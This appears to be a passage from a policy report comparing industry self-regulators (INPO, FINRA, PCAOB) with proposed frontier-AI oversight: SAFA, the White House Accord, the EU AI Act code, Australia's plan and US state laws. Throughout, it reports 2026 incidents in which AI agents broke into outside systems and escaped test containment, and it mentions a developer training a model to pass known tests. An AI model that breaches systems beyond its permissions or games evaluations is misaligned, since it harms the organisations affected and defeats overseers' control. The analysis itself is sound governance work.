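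The Boeing 737 MAX also fits this explanation. Airbus had little to fear from Boeing's troubles, and in 2019 it delivered more than twice as many aircraft as Boeing. Airbus engineers also couldn't inspect Boeing's software the way visiting engineers inspect a nuclear plant, and the FAA had left much of its checking to Boeing.

Three industries are still too few to establish a theory with three conditions. INPO had all three conditions at once, so we can't tell from its record which of them mattered. Researchers also developed the explanation partly by comparing INPO with Responsible Care, so those two cases can't independently test it. Industries also don't adopt such schemes at random. Jennifer Nash, who reviewed the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought dangerous. Such firms would probably have faced more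 pressure to improve than other firms, even without a code.

INPO also benefited from a lack of competition between utilities, which the explanation leaves out. In its first decades, most American utilities were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so an engineer from Ohio could learn everything about a plant in Georgia without taking any of its customers. Airlines do compete, but seldom by claiming to be safer than their rivals, so they too lose little by sharing safety data.

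Offshore drilling lacked this advantage. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the oil spill commission was considering a body like INPO that might give its evaluations to insurers and regulators. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* objected that oil companies would worry about exposing proprietary information, and that joint action raised competition-law problems that hardly troubled regulated utilities. The commission wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the institute set up its own safety centre in 2011.

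### Which conditions hold among frontier developers

Developers are partly exposed to each other's accidents. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, and that this creates a collective action problem. The smaller incidents of 2026 had mixed effects. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, while Australia is planning a law for all frontier developers. Investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion four months after the break-in, even though its models had also broken into outside organisations. So far, an accident at one developer does not seem to have harmed its rivals much, and some customers may have moved to them. A catastrophe might be very different, but developers would need to fear it in advance for it to change how they treat each other.

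AI companies can see little of each other's safety work. Embedded evaluators see much more, but rivals can't read most of their best evidence. An INPO-style team that borrowed engineers from OpenAI to inspect Anthropic would have access to what the two companies most want to hide from each other. An independent staff could do the inspections instead and give the chief executives only the grades. That would preserve INPO's private meeting of chief executives, but companies would lose the practical knowledge that visiting engineers bring back.

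Another difficulty is that AI agents' behavior can change too quickly for inspections every two years. INPO could visit plants on that schedule because a reactor changes slowly, whereas OpenAI's agents went from an improvised message board to a break-in at another company in about six weeks.

Having a regulator is the least well met of the three conditions, at least in the United States, where no agency licenses frontier training runs as the NRC licenses reactors. If SAFA gave a developer the equivalent of an INPO 5, it could embarrass or expel the company, but the company would not have to stop training. INPO was in much the same position at Peach Bottom until the NRC intervened.

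On the other hand, there are only about a dozen frontier developers, fewer than the 26 nuclear utilities, so their chief executives could easily meet. Legislators could also increase the developers' shared exposure through a law like Price-Anderson, making every developer contribute to the cost of a catastrophe at any of them. Each would then have a financial reason to ask how well its rivals isolate their models. But the developers would still be competing for customers, unlike the utilities that founded INPO.

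## The securities industry's self-regulator and the AI standards body modelled on it

American securities brokers compete for the same customers, as AI developers do, but they have policed one another since 1939. Congress let them form an association for this purpose in 1938, on condition that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised it. In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies are modelling the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, but plan to run it without government supervision.

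### How FINRA works

With few exceptions, a firm that wants to deal in securities with the American public must register with the SEC and join FINRA. Expulsion from FINRA usually closes a firm because there is no rival association to join. Individual brokers also register, and FINRA can bar those responsible for a breach from the industry, which stops them from moving to another member firm.

Members fund FINRA through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. Its budget exceeds $1 billion a year. A firm that withheld its fee because it disliked a decision would lose its membership and with it the right to do business. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it an incentive to fine too much. To limit this incentive, it leaves fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets staff pay.

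FINRA's by-laws require public governors, who have no significant business ties to brokers, to outnumber governors from the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, of whom three represent small firms, one represents medium-sized firms and three represent large firms. The largest firms therefore cannot fill the board, however much they pay in fees.

FINRA drafts its own rules, usually after consulting members, and files them with the SEC. The SEC publishes each important proposal for comment and has at most 240 days from publication to decide. It must approve a rule that is consistent with securities law, even if it would have written a different one. It can also amend or delete FINRA's existing rules and add new ones. This power works like a fallback standard, since brokers who agree on a weak rule risk having the SEC replace it, although the SEC seldom does so.

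FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and the safest about every four years. If they find a serious breach, enforcement staff can take the case to a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. SEC staff inspect FINRA itself, and every three years the GAO reviews how well they do this.

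### Fines, repeat offenders and a trading scandal

In 2023 FINRA imposed nearly $90 million in fines, expelled a handful of firms, and barred or suspended several hundred people. In its largest penalty so far, in 2021, it fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers nearly $13 million in compensation. The total was roughly 0.2% of Robinhood's value when it listed on the stock market a month later, which was about $32 billion, so the threat of losing its FINRA membership must have worried the company far more than the fine.

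FINRA is less effective at removing people who break the rules. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public database to follow all registered financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which the study defined to include customer settlements, regulatory penalties and dismissals over alleged wrongdoing. At some large firms the share was above 15%. More than a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year, often at firms that already employed many offenders.

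These figures don't show whether a public agency would have done better, because there is no comparable group of American brokers outside FINRA. Some firms also settle complaints that have little merit. Still, FINRA had all these records and let most of the brokers concerned keep working. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with unusually many past offenders set money aside or accept other restrictions. By publishing its records, FINRA at least let outsiders discover the problem. An AI standards body could likewise publish each developer's incidents, but about a dozen developers would be too few for reliable statistics.

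The SEC once had to discipline the self-regulator. On Nasdaq, the market that FINRA's predecessor owned and policed, dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. As a result, the gap between their buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. Dealers in several of the biggest shares started using odd eighths almost as soon as newspapers reported the finding.

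The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had let dealers influence its enforcement and had not acted on signs of misconduct. It made the association spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement, and give the public more seats on its boards. The two economists had exposed the problem without legal powers, but they couldn't have forced the association to reform. Supervision can also fail. Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, before his enormous fraud collapsed in 2008, although the SEC had received several detailed warnings.

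### How much power a private body may hold

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, for misusing customers' money and charging them unreasonable fees, including one of $5,000 a month. Alpine appealed and kept trading. The next year FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 breaches of an order that came with the panel's decision, and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA, a private company, was unconstitutionally exercising government power.

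In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that, while Alpine's lawsuit continued, FINRA could go on with its case against the firm but could not expel it until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that expulsion would close Alpine at once, so winning an appeal later would be of little use. One of the three judges would have halted FINRA's case altogether. The Supreme Court declined to take up the dispute in 2025, leaving the larger constitutional questions open.

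A similar problem with rulemaking arose in horse racing, where Congress had created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules that the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject. In 2022 another appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional because the Commission could not change the rules. Congress gave the Commission that power about six weeks later, but lawsuits over the authority's enforcement powers continued.

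If Congress made developers join an AI body, courts would therefore probably insist that a public agency be able to rewrite the body's rules and review its most severe penalties. That would be a sensible safeguard for developers, but SEC reviews can take months or years, so the agency itself would need the power to order an immediate halt when a model had escaped. A voluntary body avoids these constitutional problems because it exercises no government power, but its penalties are weak for the same reason.

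The supervising agency would be less independent than when Congress designed FINRA. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably fire SEC commissioners at will.

### Accountants before and after Enron

Auditors of American companies used to have a much weaker form of self-regulation than brokers. From the late 1970s the large firms reviewed each other's work every three years, and in 25 years no major firm failed a review. A Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews, but the accountants' association paid for it. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to examine whether audit firms were breaking the rules on independence from their clients, for instance by holding shares in them, but the association refused to pay for the work.

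The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. A month later Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by its rival Deloitte.

Nuclear operators were much harder on each other than audit firms were. This may be partly because each utility feared an accident at any other plant, whereas an audit firm could profit from a competitor's disgrace. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, most of its clients moved to the remaining large firms. An audit firm that reviewed another too strictly could also expect a strict review in return. Frontier developers are closer to audit firms in this respect, because they too can win customers from a rival that has an accident.

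The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and must approve its rules. Any firm that audits a listed company has to register with the board. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. It is funded mostly by compulsory fees on listed companies, so audit firms can't cut off funding for an inquiry they dislike.

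PCAOB inspectors have been much more critical than the old reviewers. They found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023. They choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Some evidence suggests that inspections also improve auditors' work. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States at a time when some countries kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Other differences between the countries could explain part of this.

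Even a board that the industry neither runs nor pays for is exposed to the industry through its staff. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained secret lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. An AI developer that hired one of its former evaluators could learn in advance which tests its next model would face and train the model to pass them.

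### Hassabis's proposal and the White House version

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his plan for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. It would resemble FINRA, with funding from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarises the plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to put a model through it before deploying it in the United States.

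This last step would give the body a sanction almost as strong as FINRA's, because few developers could do without the American market. But somebody has to decide when the process has proved itself, and a developer that dislikes the tests has good reason to argue that it never has. During the voluntary period, a careful developer could lose up to 30 days to a rival that stays out. A law that set the date of the compulsory stage in advance would prevent the dispute over timing and shorten the period in which careful developers are at a disadvantage. The body would also need standards for training and internal use, because a review before release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

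Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's republication of the story, describes an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Officials drafted an executive order, according to 李. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Congress was making little progress before the November elections, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry first.

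### From Amodei's essay to SAFA

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that the industry should slow down and proposes three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress (for which he wants protection from competition law), and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to only the first step. The same day, Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal, ETV Bharat reports. Three days later OpenAI confirmed publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

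Most of what is known about the body comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its report of 24 September. SAFA would set common safety and security standards, and would have four main functions, which 李 lists:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
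- accrediting independent auditors

The third function may be the most useful, because the companies' existing commitments are vague and use different thresholds. If SAFA defined what counts as adequate monitoring during a training run, for example, an auditor could apply the same test at all three founding companies.

The founders were looking for leaders whom both American parties might trust. The people under discussion for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were also on the list. The list was provisional, and the companies had not yet formally approached everyone on it.

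The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. One option was for SAFA to add its own tests to CAISI's. The group had not decided how to divide the work or avoid duplication.

SAFA has good reasons to leave the testing to others. If developers paid it to test their models, it would have much the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies. It also might never be allowed to see the secret information that CAISI can use. SAFA could do more good by assigning and paying auditors, as the Gujarat researchers did.

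SAFA does not appear to have launched. Its founders hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and by 4 December nobody had reported that it had opened, appointed a chief executive or published a standard.

### A FINRA without its SEC

SAFA's founders borrowed FINRA's idea of an industry body that writes and applies common rules, but their plan leaves out most of FINRA's legal powers.

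| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Agreement among developers |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers serving the public | Rules undecided; no law requires anyone to join |
| Funding | Compulsory fees from more than 3,000 firms | Not announced |
| Board | Public governors outnumber those from industry | Not announced; candidates for senior posts under discussion |
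| Approval of rules | The SEC, which can also change them | No outside body |
| Checks on members | FINRA's own examiners | Accredited auditors; SAFA's own testing role in dispute |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| Appeals | FINRA's council, then the SEC and the courts | Not announced |
| Inspection of the body itself | The SEC, with reviews by the GAO | No government oversight |

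The founders could fill some of these gaps by themselves. They could give independent directors a majority and sign contracts requiring each founder to pay a fine for breaking a standard. They could also commit several years' funding in advance. Otherwise, if each founder paid a third of the budget, any one of them could remove a third of SAFA's income by leaving over an unwelcome finding.

They can't replace the SEC, however. Without a regulator above them, SAFA's members would be likely to settle on a lax standard, like the three firms with no fallback. An agency that could amend SAFA's rules would change how the members bargain. It could also act if SAFA ignored violations by a powerful member, as the SEC did after the Nasdaq scandal. Thomas therefore wants a public supervisor from the start.

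The founders reasonably reply that they asked for government involvement first and did not get it. American nuclear operators set up INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, much faster than Congress usually creates an agency. If SAFA develops sound standards and trains auditors, a later law could place it under a regulator without starting again. But legislators may think SAFA has already solved the problem. One person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer concerns about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve anything.

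Amodei, one of SAFA's founders, warned in his second essay, on 30 November, that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, and set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That makes a public supervisor for SAFA somewhat more likely, though President Trump could still veto a bill.

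### Separating the standard from the developers' money

The Council on Foreign Relations article appeared on 23 July, when a body under the SEC still seemed possible. Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, who wrote it with Kat Duffy, have held senior government posts in AI, Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The three consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable choice but say that five questions about its design are unresolved.

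The first concerns independence from the firms that pay. FINRA's majority of public governors helps, but the authors warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities. Counting public and industry seats would not reveal this.

The standards body would also have to protect secrets. Tests of frontier models would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which FINRA's examinations have never done. With early access to every developer's models, the body would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Too much control by security agencies could turn it into an arm of the intelligence services without the safeguards that usually apply to them. But if the agencies were too little involved, some of the most dangerous abilities might go unexamined, and the United States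 could first learn about them from an adversary.

The authors also doubt that the body would have enough legitimacy abroad or at home. Allies in Europe and Asia will hesitate to let an American organisation with industry funding set international standards. The American public may not trust the body if it measures only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. This second objection is harder to accept, because a body that tried to measure everything people dislike about AI would lose the narrow mandate that lets outsiders judge whether it is doing its job. Most decisions about jobs and inequality also belong to elected politicians.

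Fourth, independence is of little use without access and expertise. Developers currently decide what outsiders may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, and they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models. Finally, it is unclear how to measure AI safety, whereas FINRA's examiners can count the money in a customer's account. Models soon get top scores on existing tests, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

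To deal with these problems, the authors would separate the organisation and funding of three functions. The first is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for this, so that no AI company could use its money to influence the standard that governs it. The second is shared testing infrastructure, which developers would fund and an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain for every evaluator to use. The third is evaluation itself.

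SAFA as planned would combine much of this in one body controlled by its founders. It would write specifications, accredit the people who check them and perhaps run tests. An evaluator at SAFA might hesitate to report that a test was useless if colleagues had written it and a founder had already approved it.

Accounting shows the danger of voluntary donations. In 2001, fundraisers asked Enron for $500,000 for the body that writes international accounting standards, and the company wanted to know whether the money would bring it any access to the process. But a complete ban on industry money is probably stricter than necessary. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, compulsory fees on listed companies have funded America's accounting standards board. Companies can't use these fees as leverage because they must pay them regardless of the board's decisions. A similar levy on frontier developers would be easier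 to sustain than charitable grants, but SAFA's founders would have needed a legislature to impose it.

### The White House Accord

While SAFA was still being planned, the White House produced a simpler arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes.

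The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

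Unlike Hassabis's plan, the accord covers training as well as release, so its terms apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in. But it lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two developers could hire auditors of very different strictness and both keep their promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is close to what SAFA is supposed to do, but with Meta, Nvidia and xAI taking part.

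The accord's wording helps explain why Meta signed it. The text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg holds the same position, and he called the accord a significant positive step. Meta can fulfil the accord without accepting a standard that its rivals helped to write.

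The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines with them. The White House published these in a statement, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor, and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

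These dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the first deadline leaves only four weeks, and a company that hires a new auditor in that time will probably have settled little about what the auditor may see or publish. The internal standards are due a month after the deadline for naming auditors, so auditors may start work before they have definite standards to audit against.

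The accord has no legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or leaves. A listed company that falsely told investors it had complied could be sued for misleading them, but one that openly abandoned the accord would not be. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress did so, it would still have to decide who chooses the auditors and what happens when a company ignores them.

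## Standards backed by a public regulator in Europe, Australia and the United States

The White House Accord leaves legislators to decide later whether to make its promises law. The European Union legislated first. Its AI Act imposed broad duties on developers, and a group of experts then wrote a code of practice that explains how to fulfil them. The duties apply even to developers that decline to sign the code. The code is therefore the closest working example of a common standard backed by a regulator.

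### Who wrote the European code

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the developer must test the model, including by organised attempts to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence. The duties are broad principles that an inspector could hardly apply without more detail.

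The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to supply the detail. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the process, which began in September 2024. Developers commented on three drafts and met the experts in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access.

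This was closer to consultation than to coordinated bargaining. The experts could overrule any developer, and no developer accepted a limit in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same. But a code that nobody signed would have been little use, so the experts had reason to consider what the largest companies would accept.

The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The Commission was not obliged to do so, and it had not published what those rules would contain, so developers couldn't compare them with the drafts. The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

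### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory to it must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. The signatory must always consider four dangers: loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it defines measurable levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. It then tests the model during development and before release, and may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the time the model goes on the market, the AI Office should have a report on the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasoning.

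Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The value of the rule therefore depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on this and published its findings in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

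The code is most precise about incidents:

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An outsider can check whether a company meets these deadlines, but each one starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 old test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Until that review, the company did not know it had anything to report. A reporting rule therefore needs a monitoring rule too, or the developers that monitor their models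 least will have the fewest reporting duties.

Signatories also set their own acceptable levels of risk. The code requires them to follow the same steps and explain their decisions to the same office, but two companies can follow every step and still accept different levels of risk. The code therefore only partly solves this problem with separate safety frameworks.

### What changed between drafts

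The list of compulsory risks caused the sharpest dispute. The December 2024 draft included large-scale illegal discrimination. In March 2025 the experts moved it to a list of risks that signatories could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this narrowed the law. The final code keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look systematically for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

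Industry groups objected that the Act itself did not require outside evaluation, but the experts kept the requirement, with its exceptions. Just before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main obligations for two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models. Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the AI Office would receive a company's report too late to prevent a dangerous release.

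Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed.

Meta's refusal did little harm to the other developers, because Meta still has to comply with the Act. This is the main advantage of the European arrangement over SAFA, under which a company that stays out has no duties.

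### What a signature is worth

Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Arab48 notes that the code doesn't replace the law or exempt anyone from it. A company that doesn't sign must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

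These advantages mattered little until the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, a year after the duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

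Restricting sales is probably the stronger threat. A developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion faces a fine of at most $1.8 billion. If it earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it $6 billion in sales, more than three times as much. But European hospitals and businesses would lose the model too, so the Commission faces the same commitment problem as any government whose citizens already depend on a product.

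The Commission isn't a fully independent regulator either. The AI Office answers to politically appointed commissioners, who also conduct the EU's trade policy and much of its diplomacy. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement while Brussels hoped for a global agreement on AI after the American elections in November. An authority that wants Washington's cooperation has a reason to go easy on American companies, though it may not do so.

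Expertise is also scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 experts, appointed by the Commission in June 2026, helps make up for this. They serve in a personal capacity and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, but cannot act on those alerts themselves.

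### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright, she later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work, including how long it takes.

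The safety questions covered external evaluation, monitoring after release, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing an earlier Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their break-ins, but that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient.

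On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed to the questions, which covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

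These are good questions, and no voluntary arrangement could have compelled an answer. The Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading replies, but asking questions is the mildest step available. In mid-October Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and the Commission's account of late November mentions no penalty. Virkkunen told ECO that formal investigations were possible. Until the Commission opens one, developers can't tell how it would use its stronger powers.

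### Whether the Act covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic might avoid a penalty because the incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations, happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Several lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover the incidents, but the summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question.

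A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading stretches the text, because a company doesn't put a model on the market by losing control of it.

The Commission has a better argument under the Act's requirement that developers of models with systemic risk reduce the risks from developing those models, as well as from selling them. That requirement could cover careless testing of a model already on sale, but it would be harder to apply to the unreleased research model that led the break-in.

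Companies that signed the code promised to assess risks throughout a model's development. If the courts side with the lawyers, those promises will remain, but the Commission may be unable to punish a company for breaking them before it releases a model. The EU could settle the matter by amending the Act to mention internal use and containment explicitly. Australia is still drafting its law and can include both from the start.

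### Australia after the Medicare portal incident

Australia's government had its own reason to act, because OpenAI agents had got into a government health website that included the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, which belongs to the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's department led a rapid review of the incident. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026, the same day as its plan for mandatory standards, and Piper Alderman reports that it accepted them all. One is to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, and another is to consider changing the criminal law to deal with serious misconduct.

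The plan would impose six duties on every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. Developers would have to report incidents, publish their frameworks, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, and adapt when the rules change. Because the security duty covers development, it avoids the gap in the European Act, at least as written. All six duties follow a parliamentary committee's early advice to the prime minister in a letter of 12 October.

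Developers have no formal role in writing these standards beyond the usual consultation. Australia is therefore planning to regulate directly, without the negotiation that could reveal what each safeguard costs. It may need little negotiation if it can adopt standards that developers already have to meet elsewhere.

Most of what would make the law strict or lax is still undecided:

- The government hasn't said whether computing power, capability, revenue or something else will define a frontier company.
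- It hasn't defined a "serious risk" or an "incident", or said how many hours or days count as "rapidly".
- It has promised "significant penalties" without giving an amount or saying whether directors could be liable.
- It hasn't explained how evaluators will see enough of a model without exposing the company's secrets.

The hardest open question may be how to treat a company that reports its own mistake. The committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use information against the company that volunteered it. The government's plan doesn't mention them, although the review recommended exploring something similar for incidents and vulnerabilities. Aviation's experience supports such protection, because pilots report honest errors when they don't fear punishment. But if the protection also covered recklessness, a developer could escape a penalty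 by reporting first.

### American state laws

In the United States, states have acted before Congress, and they have divided the work of regulation in different ways. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the main laws in force or on the way. The table adds two Californian bills as they stood in 2025.

| Measure | Main task | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | State officials receive reports; the attorney general can sue | January 2026 |
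| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosure, with faster incident reports | A state office; the attorney general can sue | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits of compliance | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Certification of developers | Private bodies that the state designates | Bill |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | The state, with complaints from the public | Bill |

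SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't set its content. The state can punish a company that breaks its commitments, but it can't require stronger ones. This is weaker than the European code, which prescribes the steps a framework must include. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may worry developers more than the fine.

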